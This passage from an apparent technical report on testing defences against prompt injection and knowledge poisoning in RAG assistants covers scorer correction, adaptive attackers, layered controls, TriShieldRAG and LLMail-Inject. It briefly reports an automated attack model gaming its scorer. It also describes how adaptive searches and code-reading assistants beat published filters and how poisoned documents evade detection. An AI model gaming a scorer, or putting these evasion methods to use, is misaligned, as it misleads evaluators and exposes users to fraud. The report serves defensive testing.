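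### Correcting for a faulty scorer

In large tests, software usually decides whether each attack succeeded, and it makes mistakes. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the scorer recognises, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. If the true ASR is α, the observed rate will on average be

observed = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

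Solving for α gives the correction:

α = (observed − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose a scorer has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%, and it reports 30 successes in 1,000 attempts. The corrected ASR is (0.03 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or about 1.1%. About ten of the 30 reported successes are real, and the other 20 are false alarms from almost 990 failed attacks. The scorer also missed one real success.

The correction is sensitive to errors in the FPR. If the true FPR is 1%, the corrected ASR doubles to 2.2%, and if it is 3%, the corrected ASR is zero. The tester therefore needs a calibration set, a sample of results labelled by hand. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from both the test and the calibration set. With 500 failed and 100 successful attacks in the calibration set, the interval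 for this example is 0% to 3.0%. More than half of the uncertainty comes from estimating the FPR, so labelling more failed attacks would narrow the interval most.

Automated scorers can be much worse than the one in this example. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares several scorers with the majority votes of human reviewers on 596 model responses. A classifier trained for the task recognised 97% of the harmful responses, while three general language models used as scorers recognised between 6% and 65%. Adding harmless framing around an unchanged harmful response reversed the language models' verdicts in 57% to 100% of cases.

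A scorer that misses most successful attacks can also report a rate of zero when some attacks succeeded. The correction can't fix this, because if the scorer reports no successes, the corrected rate is zero or less whatever its TPR. *Catching One in Five* (2026) concludes that a reported rate of 0% can't bound the true rate without independent human labels. If labels show that the scorer recognises 20% of real successes, the tester can divide the upper bound by 0.2. For 500 attempts with no reported successes, this raises the bound from 0.6% to 3%.

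False positives also accumulate over repeated attempts. A scorer with an FPR of 2% that checks 100 failed attempts has an 87% chance of reporting at least one success, if its errors are independent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes a case in which the jailbreak method with the highest reported ASR had the lowest after correction for false positives. Testers can limit this problem by having people check at least the reported successes.

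### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare, and each must be a valid measurement of its quantity. Confidence intervals account for chance but not for differences in what the tests measured, so narrow intervals are not enough to make two rates comparable.

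Attack success rates (ASRs) are often based on different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a comparison by Huang and colleagues (2023), who reported an ASR of 89% for their new jailbreak method and 31% for an established one. The new method was scored on a response chosen from 392 for each request, while the established method had only one. With 392 independent attempts, even a 1% chance of success per attempt would give an ASR of 98%, so the result doesn't show that the new method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model without any jailbreak and sampled 50 responses to each. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, although with a different scorer.

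Using the same scorer for both systems doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example where two systems both have a true ASR of 50% and the scorer is correct 80% of the time on each, yet the expected measured ASRs are 46% and 60%. This happens if the scorer has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on one system, but 90% and 30% on the other. They recommend reporting the scorer's errors separately for each system and attack method.

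The test cases also have to represent the harm being tested. When Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten requests that a published study had treated as violations of OpenAI's rules on political activities, they found only one clear violation. A poisoning test has the same problem if some of the attacker's "false" answers are arguably correct.

These conditions rule out some comparisons between RAG defences. RAGuard's attack success rate of zero doesn't show that it is better than TrustRAG, which had a rate of 5% against PoisonedRAG. The two defences faced different attacks, and the upper bound on RAGuard's rate is 4.2%, close to TrustRAG's 5%. A fair comparison would test both defences on the same attacks and questions, with the same number of attempts, and check the scorer on both.

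## What happens to the results when the attacker knows the controls?

The upper bounds in the last section hold only for attempts like those in the test. Suppose the building firm makes 3,000 clean attempts with a static attack set, a fixed list of attacks written without knowledge of the control. The firm learns that similar attacks rarely succeed, but it learns very little about attacks someone could write after reading the filter's documentation. An adaptive attacker knows or learns how the controls work and changes the attack accordingly. Many defences that looked almost perfect against fixed lists have failed against such attackers.

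### What the test has to specify

The word "adaptive" covers attackers of very different strength, so a test report has to state what its attacker could do. For the firm's assistant, the main choices are these:

| | Weaker attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge** | Knows only that the firm uses an assistant | Has the filter's code and thresholds |
| **Access** | Can email an invoice but can't ask questions | Can upload several documents and question the assistant |
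| **Feedback** | Learns weeks later whether a payment arrived | Gets the answer and the filter's score after every attempt |
| **Attempts** | One invoice a month | Hundreds of tries on a private copy |

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access to the model. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can observe its internal states. A weaker attacker can send inputs and see the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs. The weakest can send inputs but sees only the finished text.

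A RAG test also has to define the attacker's access to the corpus. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) let the attacker insert or edit a set number of documents per target question, spread over a set number of user identities. The attacker can query the system as a user and learn whether a document reached the model, but can't alter the model's weights or tamper with the index in any other way.

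Kumar and Sahaym also assume that the attacker knows the filter's algorithm and thresholds. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle, a 19th-century rule of cryptography that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows its design. Designs leak, and many RAG filters are public models that an attacker can download and practise on.

The number of attempts to allow is harder to choose because it has no natural limit. Nasr and colleagues allowed their automated search 800 queries per case. They argue that a defence should not count as computationally secure if a cluster of graphics processors could overcome it in a day. An operator can avoid relying on a single limit by reporting the ASR at several, such as after 1, 10, 100 and 800 attempts.

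### The worst attack sets the result

Suppose the firm tries three attacks on the same configuration, and they succeed 2%, 5% and 60% of the time. The average is 22%, but it describes no real attacker, since someone who knows all three would use the last. The result for the configuration is therefore the highest rate among all the attacks tried:

measured ASR(c) = max ASR(a, c), over all attacks a in the set A

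Here c is the configuration and A is the set of attacks that the testers tried within the stated budget. A better attack may exist outside A, so the measured value is a lower bound on the true worst case. The measured residual risk is also a lower bound, because the ASR is one of its factors. As Nasr and colleagues point out, testers who fail to break a defence haven't proved that it is robust.

This lower bound is consistent with the upper bounds in the last section, which apply only to the success rate of the attack tested there.

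If different attacks work on different cases, a capable attacker will choose between them, so the tester should count a case as broken when any attack within the budget succeeds. The tester should also rerun the best attack on fresh cases, because the highest of many noisy results is partly luck. If 20 attacks each have a true success rate of 2% and each gets 50 attempts, there is an 80% chance that at least one shows a rate of 6% or more.

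The effect of a control is the difference between the results of the worst attack with the control off and the worst attack with it on. Comparing a static attack on the undefended system with an adaptive attack on the defended one would mix the effect of the control with the effect of a better attacker.

### Twelve defences under stronger attack

Nasr and colleagues, whose study appeared at USENIX Security 2026, tested 12 published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. They attacked each defence with the known technique they expected to work best. In these techniques, an automated attacker proposes texts, scores the system's responses and revises the most promising ones. These adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, whereas most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero.

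The table shows results with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 80 cases from AgentDojo, the set of simulated workplaces that CAISI also used. The static attack is a standard template that comes with AgentDojo. The median number of queries is calculated only from the cases in which the search succeeded.

| Defence | What it does | Static ASR | Adaptive ASR | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
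|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | Classifies text as safe or malicious | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Protect AI | Classifies text as safe or malicious | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
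| Model Armor | Google's proprietary detector | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and flags repeated actions | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or malicious | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

An operator who tested MELON and PIGuard only with the template would have measured an ASR of zero for both. Against adaptive attacks, PIGuard reduced the ASR by 29 percentage points compared with the undefended system, but the assistant completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. The two defences that only change the prompt barely affected ordinary use but gave almost no protection.

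The GPT-5 Mini results show how a static test can fail without anyone noticing. The template succeeded 0% of the time both with every defence and with none, so it fails the positive control. The adaptive search succeeded in 75% of undefended cases and in 47% to 81% of defended ones.

Training a model on examples of attacks didn't help much either. Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 trained to resist injection, had a reported ASR of 2% on AgentDojo's static attacks, but the adaptive search raised it to 96%. The best attacks on the two jailbreak defences succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers. Nasr and colleagues argue that training on a fixed set of attacks doesn't prepare a model for attacks outside that set.

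They also ran a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. People and the automated search both attempted 29 of the same cases. The search succeeded in 69% of them, the best individual among those who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%, and at least one participant succeeded in every case. The worst-attack rule therefore gives 100%, although the participants as a group had far more chances than a single search run.

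Automated attackers also exploit mistakes in the scorer. In one test, the attack model found a way to earn high scores that did not reflect how well the defence worked. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked every successful attack by hand. An adaptive test needs this check more than a static one does, because its search selects for texts that the scorer gets wrong.

An earlier study, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025), reached similar conclusions with white-box attackers. It tested eight defences on 100 cases, using one assistant built on Vicuna-7B and another built on Llama 3 8B. Without a defence, the original attacks succeeded 56% of the time on the Vicuna assistant and 9% on the Llama assistant. Most of the defences lowered the Vicuna figure, in one case to 12%. Zhan and colleagues then adapted the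 attacks, which succeeded more than 50% of the time against every defence on both assistants. One trained detector had flagged 61% of the original attacks, but it flagged only 1% of the adapted ones on the Vicuna assistant and 10% on the Llama assistant.

The 9% success rate against the undefended second assistant comes from static attacks. An adapted attack would probably have succeeded more often even without the defences, so the rise to over 50% doesn't mean that the defences made the assistant less safe. Both models are also small and old, and the attacks required access to their internals, which an outsider doesn't have with a commercial model. The search by Nasr and colleagues needed no such access and still broke most defences on much stronger models.

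### How much knowledge, feedback and persistence each add

One test by Nasr and colleagues separates the effect of knowing the defence from the effect of adaptive search. With MELON protecting Llama 3.3, the static template succeeded 23% of the time. The adaptive search reached 76% without any information about the defence, and 95% when the attacker had its full description and code. MELON works only if an injected instruction also takes effect in its hidden second run, which an attacker who knows about that run can prevent. Keeping the design secret would have stopped some of these attacks, but most succeeded without knowledge of it.

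Attackers no longer need much expertise to learn how a defence works. *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, presented at a NeurIPS 2025 workshop, reports that coding assistants such as Claude Code can read a defence's code, identify its hidden prompts and assumptions, and write attacks tailored to them. In tests on MELON, DataSentinel and DRIFT, these attacks raised success rates by up to 50–60%, apparently in percentage points. This is the largest increase observed, and a typical one may be much smaller. Operators can cheaply use the same method on their own systems by giving a coding assistant their filter's configuration and an isolated copy of the system to attack.

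*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), an ICML 2026 benchmark, measured what happens when an attacker can learn from failed attempts. In each of 21 scenarios, one language model, the attacker, writes malicious content, and another, the defender, performs a task that includes it, such as assessing a vendor or drafting replies to support tickets. The attacker sees the defender's response and can try again, for up to 15 attempts, while the defender treats each attempt as new. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles across 945 contests.

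| Attempts allowed | Opus 4.6 defends | GPT-5.4 defends | Gemini 2.5 Pro defends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

The rates were still rising at the 15th attempt, so they understate what a more patient attacker would achieve. (An earlier abstract on the ICML listing gives 8.3% to 19.0% for 15 attempts.)

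Some of the increase could come from repetition alone. Across all three defenders, 0.3% of first attempts succeeded. At that rate, 15 independent attempts would produce at least one success about 4.7% of the time, compared with the measured 11.4%. However, the 0.3% is based on only three successes. Jain and colleagues provide better evidence from a separate experiment on three scenarios. They gave one group of attackers their earlier attempts and the defender's replies, and withheld both from another group. Each attacker had up to 15 attempts. Those with the history succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, and those without it in none. The 95% interval for the second group's success rate extends to 9.6%, still far below the first group's 36%.

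A tester who sends a fixed list 15 times gives the attacker more attempts but no feedback, so the test may miss most of what a real attacker would find by learning from each reply.

The choice of attacker also changed the results. With GPT-5.4 defending, Opus's attacks succeeded in 15.2% of contests and GPT-5.4's in 6.7%. An operator who uses the same model to attack and defend could therefore underestimate the risk by more than half. Pooling all three attackers produced 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best attacker alone, but required three times as many contests.

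Successful attacks are worth recording, but a low success rate when they are replayed against a different model is weak evidence of safety. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful sequences of inputs, which worked again in 67% of trials against the same model and 12% against the other two models. After a change of model, testers should therefore let the attacker adapt again.

The benchmark has no retrieval step and no working tools, and most combinations of model and scenario had only five contests, so the exact rates don't apply to a RAG system. The effect of feedback is more likely to apply, if the attacker can observe how the system responds.

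### Do the results apply to poisoned facts?

None of these experiments tested knowledge poisoning. Apart from the two jailbreak defences, the studies by Nasr and colleagues and by Zhan and colleagues covered only injection, as did *Locks Tested Without Burglars*. The benchmark by Jain and colleagues mainly covers injection and the disclosure of secrets.

Poisoning may be easier than injection in some ways and harder in others. It may be easier because a notice with a wrong bank account can look exactly like a genuine one, whereas a control can look for injected instructions to do something the user didn't request. It may be harder because the poisoned document has to be retrieved for the right question and may have to compete with correct documents. An outsider who can't question the assistant also gets little feedback. Success rates from injection tests therefore shouldn't be used to estimate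 poisoning risk.

Kumar and Sahaym's October 2026 preprint provides more direct evidence. They examined 21 published evaluations of poisoning defences and found that many used texts with an obvious sign of poisoning. In eight, the texts verifiably contained the target question word for word, which the released PoisonedRAG code inserts by default. Another five used texts with unusual length or repetition. A filter can score well on such a test by detecting these signs, which an attacker doesn't need to include. The eight include the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, in which TrustRAG reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate to 5%.

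Kumar and Sahaym removed the question from PoisonedRAG's poisoned texts and changed nothing else. The retriever still selected 93% of them for their target questions. They then tested a filter called RAGuard, which shares only its name with the two-part defence by Kumar, Nielson and colleagues. It looks for passages that are unusually similar to the question or whose two halves differ in how predictable they are. Removing the question raised the share of poisoned texts the filter missed from 19% to 76%.

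*Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025), which introduced RAGuard, had reached a much more favourable conclusion. It reported that the filter remained highly effective against texts paraphrased by GPT-4 and texts rewritten by hand. These attacks were adaptive in that they were designed to evade the filter, but there is no sign that the attacker could observe its decisions and try again. Kumar and Sahaym found no published code and had to rebuild RAGuard, so differences in implementation may also explain part of the gap.

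They found a similar weakness in TrustRAG's first filter on medical documents. The filter caught every poisoned text when these differed in length from the genuine ones, but missed 83% when the lengths matched. This doesn't mean that 83% of attacks would succeed, because TrustRAG also has a later stage that uses the model's own knowledge. Mohanty and colleagues also report that the first layer of TriShieldRAG failed against the mildest adaptive attacker they could devise.

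Kumar and Sahaym's own experimental filter did no better. An attacker who knew how it worked got 97.7% of poisoned documents past it. On medical texts with matched lengths, the filter's AUC was still 0.953, meaning that it usually ranked poisoned texts as more suspicious than genuine ones. But it missed 98.6% of the poisoned texts because their scores had fallen below the threshold in use. A new threshold that flagged 5% of genuine texts would have reduced the misses to 32%. A high AUC therefore does not show that a filter will stop poisoned documents at the operator's chosen threshold. Of the 21 evaluations, 12 reported no false positive rate at that threshold.

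### Are these attackers too strong?

Critics could reasonably object that few firms will ever face an attacker with the filter's code, its confidence scores and 800 attempts. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) acknowledge a similar limit in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, which describes the public competition on which CAISI also reported. Participants could see the whole conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. The researchers call these conditions more permissive than typical real ones and say that their results don't estimate how often attacks happen in practice. Attackers' success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

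Nasr and colleagues also accept that detectors are useful because they block unsophisticated attacks, and their competition provides some evidence for this. MELON lowered the share of successful submissions for five of six models, for example from 11.1% to 0.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning. A reduction of that size matters if an attacker gets only a few tries, even though somebody eventually succeeded.

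But the attackers in these studies often needed fewer resources than the objection suggests. In the table above, the median successful search took between 13 and 46 queries. Someone with a copy of a public detector can make those queries where the operator can't see or limit them. One skilled person can also share a working attack with others. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that transferred across 21 of the competition's 41 scenarios and several families of models.

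The objection is about how common strong attackers are, which an operator should estimate separately from how often they succeed. Suppose, with invented figures, that the building firm receives 40 malicious invoices a year. Of these, 36 copy known attacks and succeed 1% of the time, while four come from someone who has studied the filter and succeed 70% of the time. The firm should expect about 3.2 successes a year, including 2.8 from the four skilled attempts. If it had relied on a static test alone and applied the 1% rate to all 40 invoices, it would have expected 0.4. If the firm has good reason to expect only one skilled attempt every ten years, the static result is a much better guide.

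The operator can also make the weaker attacker more realistic by limiting how many documents a new supplier may submit, hiding filter scores from users and raising an alert after repeated rejections. The test should then apply the same limits, except to anything the attacker could practise elsewhere. Jain and colleagues provide some evidence that it helps the defender to remember earlier attempts. When the defender could see them and the attacker's instructions stayed the same, the ASR fell from 57% to 31%.

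### Has any recent defence held up?

As of October 2026, no published defence against poisoned facts appears to have withstood adaptive testing by people other than its designers. Independent testing of models against injection continues. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe has returned several times, most recently in August 2026. However, it tests how well models resist injection, not whether a particular RAG filter works.

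The result closest to a success is for a filter that checks answers for secrets. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker adapted over hundreds of rounds and made more than 20,000 attacks on nine defence configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The filter, which was ordinary application code that checked each answer before the user saw it, let through no secrets in 15,000 attacks. If the attacks were independent, the 95% upper bound on the leak rate would be 0.02%, but they were not independent, because they came from a single adapting attacker. The filter also had an easier task than a poisoning control, because a program can check an answer for a known secret but can't check it against a list of every false statement an attacker might plant.

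Jain and colleagues had more limited success with a paragraph telling the model to distrust later additions that contradict the main text. Across six scenarios, it lowered an adaptive attacker's ASR from 41% to 26%. Successes fell from 13 and 10 out of 45 to zero in two scenarios involving false claims of authority, but stayed at 18 out of 45 in a scenario about disclosing a secret. The same instruction would be difficult to apply in a RAG system, where the order of the retrieved passages doesn't indicate which are genuine.

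Nasr and colleagues left out one family of defences, in which the assistant decides on its actions before it reads any untrusted text. In most of their cases, the attack could not have worked against such a defence, because the assistant would have read the planted text after it had settled its plan. This restriction also prevents the assistant from doing tasks in which the right action depends on a document's contents.

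## Do several layers protect more than one?

Single defences have failed under adaptive attack, but operators seldom rely on just one, and a combination might have done better. The usual argument for combining controls is based on multiplying their miss rates. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks, and the misses are independent, then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of attacks get past all three. Misses are independent when an attack that has passed one layer is no more likely than any other attack to pass the next.

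### How a small overlap changes the result

Suppose that 5% of attacks share a trait that all three layers miss, and that each layer independently misses 10% of the other attacks. The share that gets through is now

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1³ ≈ 0.051, or about 5.1%

This is about 50 times the rate in the first calculation. Nearly all of it comes from the overlap, so a fourth layer with the same blind spot would lower the rate only to 5.01%.

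A tester who measured each layer separately would not notice the overlap. Each layer would miss 14.5% of attacks (the shared 5% plus a tenth of the remaining 95%), and multiplying the three rates would predict that 0.3% get through. The correct calculation uses conditional rates, in which the vertical bar means "given that":

P(all three miss) = P(1 misses) × P(2 misses | 1 missed) × P(3 misses | 1 and 2 missed)

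| Layer | Misses when tested alone | Misses among attacks that passed the earlier layers |
|---|---|---|
| First | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| Second | 14.5% | 41% |
| Third | 14.5% | 86% |

The layers look equally good when tested alone, but the third stops only about one in seven of the attacks that reach it.

We can therefore infer very little about the combination from the separate rates. If each layer either blocks an attack or leaves it unchanged, the combined miss rate could be anywhere from zero to the lowest separate rate, which is 14.5% here. It would be zero if the layers caught everything the others missed. But some layers may also remove genuine documents or choose between answers, and a combination that includes them can do worse than one of its layers alone.

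### Why layers fail together

A common-cause failure occurs when several layers fail together because they depend on the same input or assumption. The building firm considered accepting invoices only from registered suppliers, adding an injection classifier and requiring a manager's approval. Suppose an attacker takes over a real supplier's email account and sends an invoice with false bank details. The invoice passes the supplier rule because the address is genuine, and it passes the classifier because it contains no instructions to the model. The manager then reads the assistant's summary, recognises the supplier's name and approves the payment.

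The manager relies on a summary of the same false invoice, so the approval is not an independent check. If the manager instead called the supplier on a number already on file, the approval would depend on information the attacker had not tampered with.

Software layers can also share less visible causes of failure. Two classifiers trained on the same examples may have the same gaps, and two checks that use the same language model may make the same mistakes. A filter and a ranking step that both rely on a document's source label will both fail if the label is wrong.

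### Testing a later layer on what gets through

A tester needs 29 clean attempts to show that one layer misses less than 10% of attacks. Testing three layers this way takes 87 attempts, and multiplying the results suggests a combined miss rate below 0.1%. Testing the same claim directly takes about 3,000 clean attempts on the whole system. The difference comes entirely from assuming that the layers fail independently, which the 87 attempts did not test.

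The tester should therefore test each later layer on attacks that have passed the earlier ones. This is difficult if the first layer is effective. If it stops 99% of 1,000 attacks, only ten reach the second layer. Even if the second layer stops all ten, its true miss rate could be as high as 26%. Switching off the first layer would send more attacks to the second, but the first layer would have caught most of them.

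A better method is to collect attacks that pass the first layer and use them to test the second. Mohanty and colleagues used this method in their tests of TriShieldRAG. Before each adaptive test, a program scored every malicious document with the real first layer and stopped the test if that layer would have blocked any of them. The tester should still run the complete system to find out how often the first layer fails, because this method only measures how well the later layers work after that failure.

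### The three layers of TriShieldRAG

In a 2026 preprint, Mohanty and colleagues describe TriShieldRAG, which they designed so that a false document would have to get past three different checks. The first layer examines each document at ingestion for repetitive wording, patterns typical of planted text and unusual distance from the rest of the corpus, and blocks any document that scores 0.5 or more.

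The second layer ranks the retrieved documents by trust:

trust = 0.45 × provenance + 0.35 × consistency + 0.20 × relevance

Provenance depends on the document's source label, consistency depends on how many words the document shares with the other retrieved documents, and relevance depends on the retriever's score. The layer drops documents with a trust score below 0.35.

The third layer has Claude, Mistral Small and Llama 3.2 answer the question from the same remaining documents. The system accepts an answer if at least two models agree. Otherwise, it discards the least trusted third of the documents, retrieves again and holds one more vote. It returns the result of that vote even if the models still disagree.

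Mohanty and colleagues ran tests on Natural Questions with all 2,681,468 passages and 100 target questions. For each question, they planted the five false documents released with PoisonedRAG, and the system retrieved five documents. They repeated the test on HotpotQA and then adapted the attack to the first layer. The table shows the average attack success rate (ASR).

| Question set | Defence | Standard attack | Adapted attack |
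|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | None | 79% | 56% |
| Natural Questions | Perplexity filter and duplicate removal | 77% | 56% |
| Natural Questions | TriShieldRAG | 1% | 62% |
| HotpotQA | None | 89% | 86% |
| HotpotQA | Perplexity filter and duplicate removal | 85% | 85% |
| HotpotQA | TriShieldRAG | 10% | 85% |

The first layer was responsible for the entire fall from 79% to 1%. In every trial, it blocked the false documents for 99 of the 100 questions, so the other two layers had almost no false documents left to stop. Its success depended on a surface feature. Every false document contained the exact target question, which gave it a score of exactly 0.5. If the rule had blocked only scores above 0.5, all the false documents would have entered the index.

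Without this feature, the documents scored between 0.10 and 0.31. All 500 passed the first layer on each of Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO. The attacker wrote no new false text, ran no search and had no access to the retriever. The first layer's distance check also didn't work, because the software never calculated its reference point. A working check might have caught some of the adapted documents.

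### Was it worse than no defence?

Mohanty and colleagues conclude that TriShieldRAG was harmful on Natural Questions, where the adapted attack succeeded 62% of the time with the defence and 56% without it. They note that the success rate with the defence varied by only about a percentage point between trials. But every trial used the same 100 questions, so this variation reflects only randomness in the models' answers.

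Parts of the preprint mention three trials, but the individual results list four for Natural Questions and three for HotpotQA. This matters little here, because repeating the same questions can't replace testing new ones.

The published results for each question allow a better comparison. On Natural Questions, the attack succeeded more often with the defence on 21 questions, less often on seven and equally often on 72. On ten of the 21, the difference was a single trial out of four. On average, the attack's success rate was 6.5 percentage points higher with the defence, with a 95% interval across questions from about 0 to 13. This suggests that the defence made the attack more successful but doesn't establish it. On HotpotQA, the attack succeeded more often with the defence on six questions and less often on seven, which doesn't suggest harm or benefit.

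The defended system also answered by a vote among three models, while the undefended one used a single model. Mohanty and colleagues found that on several questions Claude answered correctly or noticed the contradiction, but the two smaller models outvoted it. Some of the apparent harm may therefore come from adding weaker models. Testing the three-model vote alone would help separate this effect from that of the first two layers, but Mohanty and colleagues leave a controlled ablation for later work.

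An attacker can choose which attack to use, so the fairest comparison sets the best attack on each system side by side:

| Question set | Best attack without defence | Best attack with TriShieldRAG | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 79% | 62% | 17 points |
| HotpotQA | 89% | 85% | 4 points |

By this measure, TriShieldRAG helped on Natural Questions, because it forced the attacker to give up a feature that made the attack more effective. But the reduction was far smaller than the 78 points in the standard test. With only 100 questions, the four-point reduction on HotpotQA could easily be due to chance. Both reductions may also be overestimates, since a stronger attacker might succeed even more often against the defended system.

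### Why the second layer did not compensate

The consistency score relies on genuine documents supporting each other and a false one standing out. Mohanty and colleagues expected it to work as long as fewer than half of the retrieved documents were false. To check, they varied the share of false documents and found the point at which the false ones began to look more consistent than the genuine ones.

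| Question set | Share of false documents at the reversal | False documents needed among five |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.214 | 2 |
| HotpotQA | 0.251 | 2 |
| MS-MARCO | 0.558 | 3 |

The reversal can occur while false documents are still a minority because the score counts shared words, not documents. False documents written to support the same claim share many words, while genuine documents on a subject may use different words to describe it. The genuine passages in MS-MARCO are short web texts with much repeated wording, which may explain why the reversal came later there.

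Mohanty and colleagues proposed a formula for the reversal point and, before testing MS-MARCO, predicted a value below 0.214. They measured 0.558 and so rejected the formula. An operator using such a score would have to measure the reversal point on its own corpus, and measure it again if changes to the search settings alter the mix of retrieved documents.

The test also gave the second layer an unrealistic advantage. The false documents carried a source label that identified them as poisoned, which a real attacker would not supply. The label lowered their trust score by 0.18 compared with documents from an unknown source, so they would have ranked higher without it. Even with the label, the average false document on Natural Questions scored between 0.39 and 0.44, above the 0.35 needed to avoid removal.

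### Three models reading the same documents

Mohanty and colleagues chose models from three companies, hoping they would make different mistakes. To test the vote, they bypassed the first layer and set the number of false documents in the context directly. The table shows single runs on the 100 Natural Questions targets. Agreement is the average level of agreement among the models, where 1 means they all gave the same answer.

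| False documents among five | ASR | Agreement | Questions on which the system discarded a genuine document after a split vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 | 11 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 | 6 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 | 1 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 | 0 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 | 0 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 | 0 |

When all five documents were false, the attack succeeded 99% of the time and agreement among the models reached its highest value, 0.96. The models came from different companies, but they all read the same perfectly consistent evidence, so their agreement didn't show that the answer was true.

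In the table, agreement fell as the number of false documents rose from zero to three, and increased only when no genuine document was left. This doesn't support the general claim by Mohanty and colleagues that agreement is anti-correlated with correctness. Agreement of about 0.95 can accompany almost entirely correct or almost entirely false answers, so a higher agreement threshold for accepting an answer would not separate the two.

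The table also casts doubt on their explanation for the possible harm. They argue that the second layer ranked false documents above genuine ones, so the system discarded genuine documents after a split vote. But in the controlled test, this never happened when three or more of the five documents were false. The source labels also helped genuine documents keep a higher average trust score than false ones on Natural Questions. A simpler explanation for the high ASR is that the models followed the majority of the documents they read.

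The system discarded genuine documents most often when there was no attack, on 11 of 100 questions, because the models sometimes phrased the same fact differently and the system counted this as disagreement. The vote also needs three model calls per question, or six after a split, compared with one for the undefended system.

Voting can still help when one model makes a mistake that the others don't share, such as misreading a date. But it can protect against a poisoned context only if the models use different evidence, for example if each one answers from a separate passage.

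### LLMail-Inject and the value of different defences

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition that tested single and combined defences against people who knew which defences were in use. The target was a simulated email assistant that retrieved messages to answer a user's request. Participants sent one email per attempt, trying to make the assistant send a message the user had not requested. They could see whether the assistant had retrieved their email, whether a detector had flagged it and whether the assistant had used its sending tool, but not what the model wrote.

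Over two rounds, 839 people made 208,095 distinct submissions. The first round had 40 levels, each combining one of four retrieval settings, one of two models and either a single defence or all of them. Abdelnabi and colleagues measured the team success rate, which is the share of teams that eventually solved a level among those that attempted it. The table shows this rate for GPT-4o-mini in the hardest retrieval setting, where the attacker also had to extract a figure from another email.

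| Defence | What it does | Team success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shield | Classifies text as an attack or harmless | 60.0% |
| Spotlighting | Marks the emails as data that the model should not obey | 52.9% |
| TaskTracker | Looks in the model's internal states for a change of task | 44.0% |
| LLM judge | Asks a language model whether an email contains an attack | 31.8% |
| All four | Requires one email to get past every defence | 16.6% |

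Attackers succeeded against the combined defences about half as often as against the best single defence. If success against each defence had been independent, the combined rate would have been the product of the four individual rates, 4.4%, about a quarter of the measured 16.6%. Attacker skill links these successes, because a team that can beat the LLM judge is also more likely to beat the other defences. The comparison is rough, since it includes at most 62 teams and different teams attempted different levels. If mainly the stronger teams attempted the full combination, 16.6% overstates how often an average team would succeed against it.

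According to the Microsoft Security Response Center's post *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)*, the highest-scoring team was one person, who solved 36 of the 40 levels. Eight levels used all the defences, so this person must have beaten the full combination in at least four of them.

Several of the winners reported that an email that got past the LLM judge usually got past Prompt Shield and TaskTracker unchanged, but that Spotlighting required a different approach. Prompt Shield and TaskTracker had also been trained partly on the same private data, which may be another reason the same emails got past both. For an operator that already has a strong judge, a defence that forces attackers to change their approach may therefore add more protection than another detector.

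The retrieval setting had less effect than one might expect. The table shows the average number of attempts before a team's first success, counting only teams that succeeded.

| Retrieval setting | Prompt Shield | TaskTracker | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two latest emails, attack last | 157 | 224 | 677 |
| Ten latest emails, attack in the middle | 49 | 129 | 225 |
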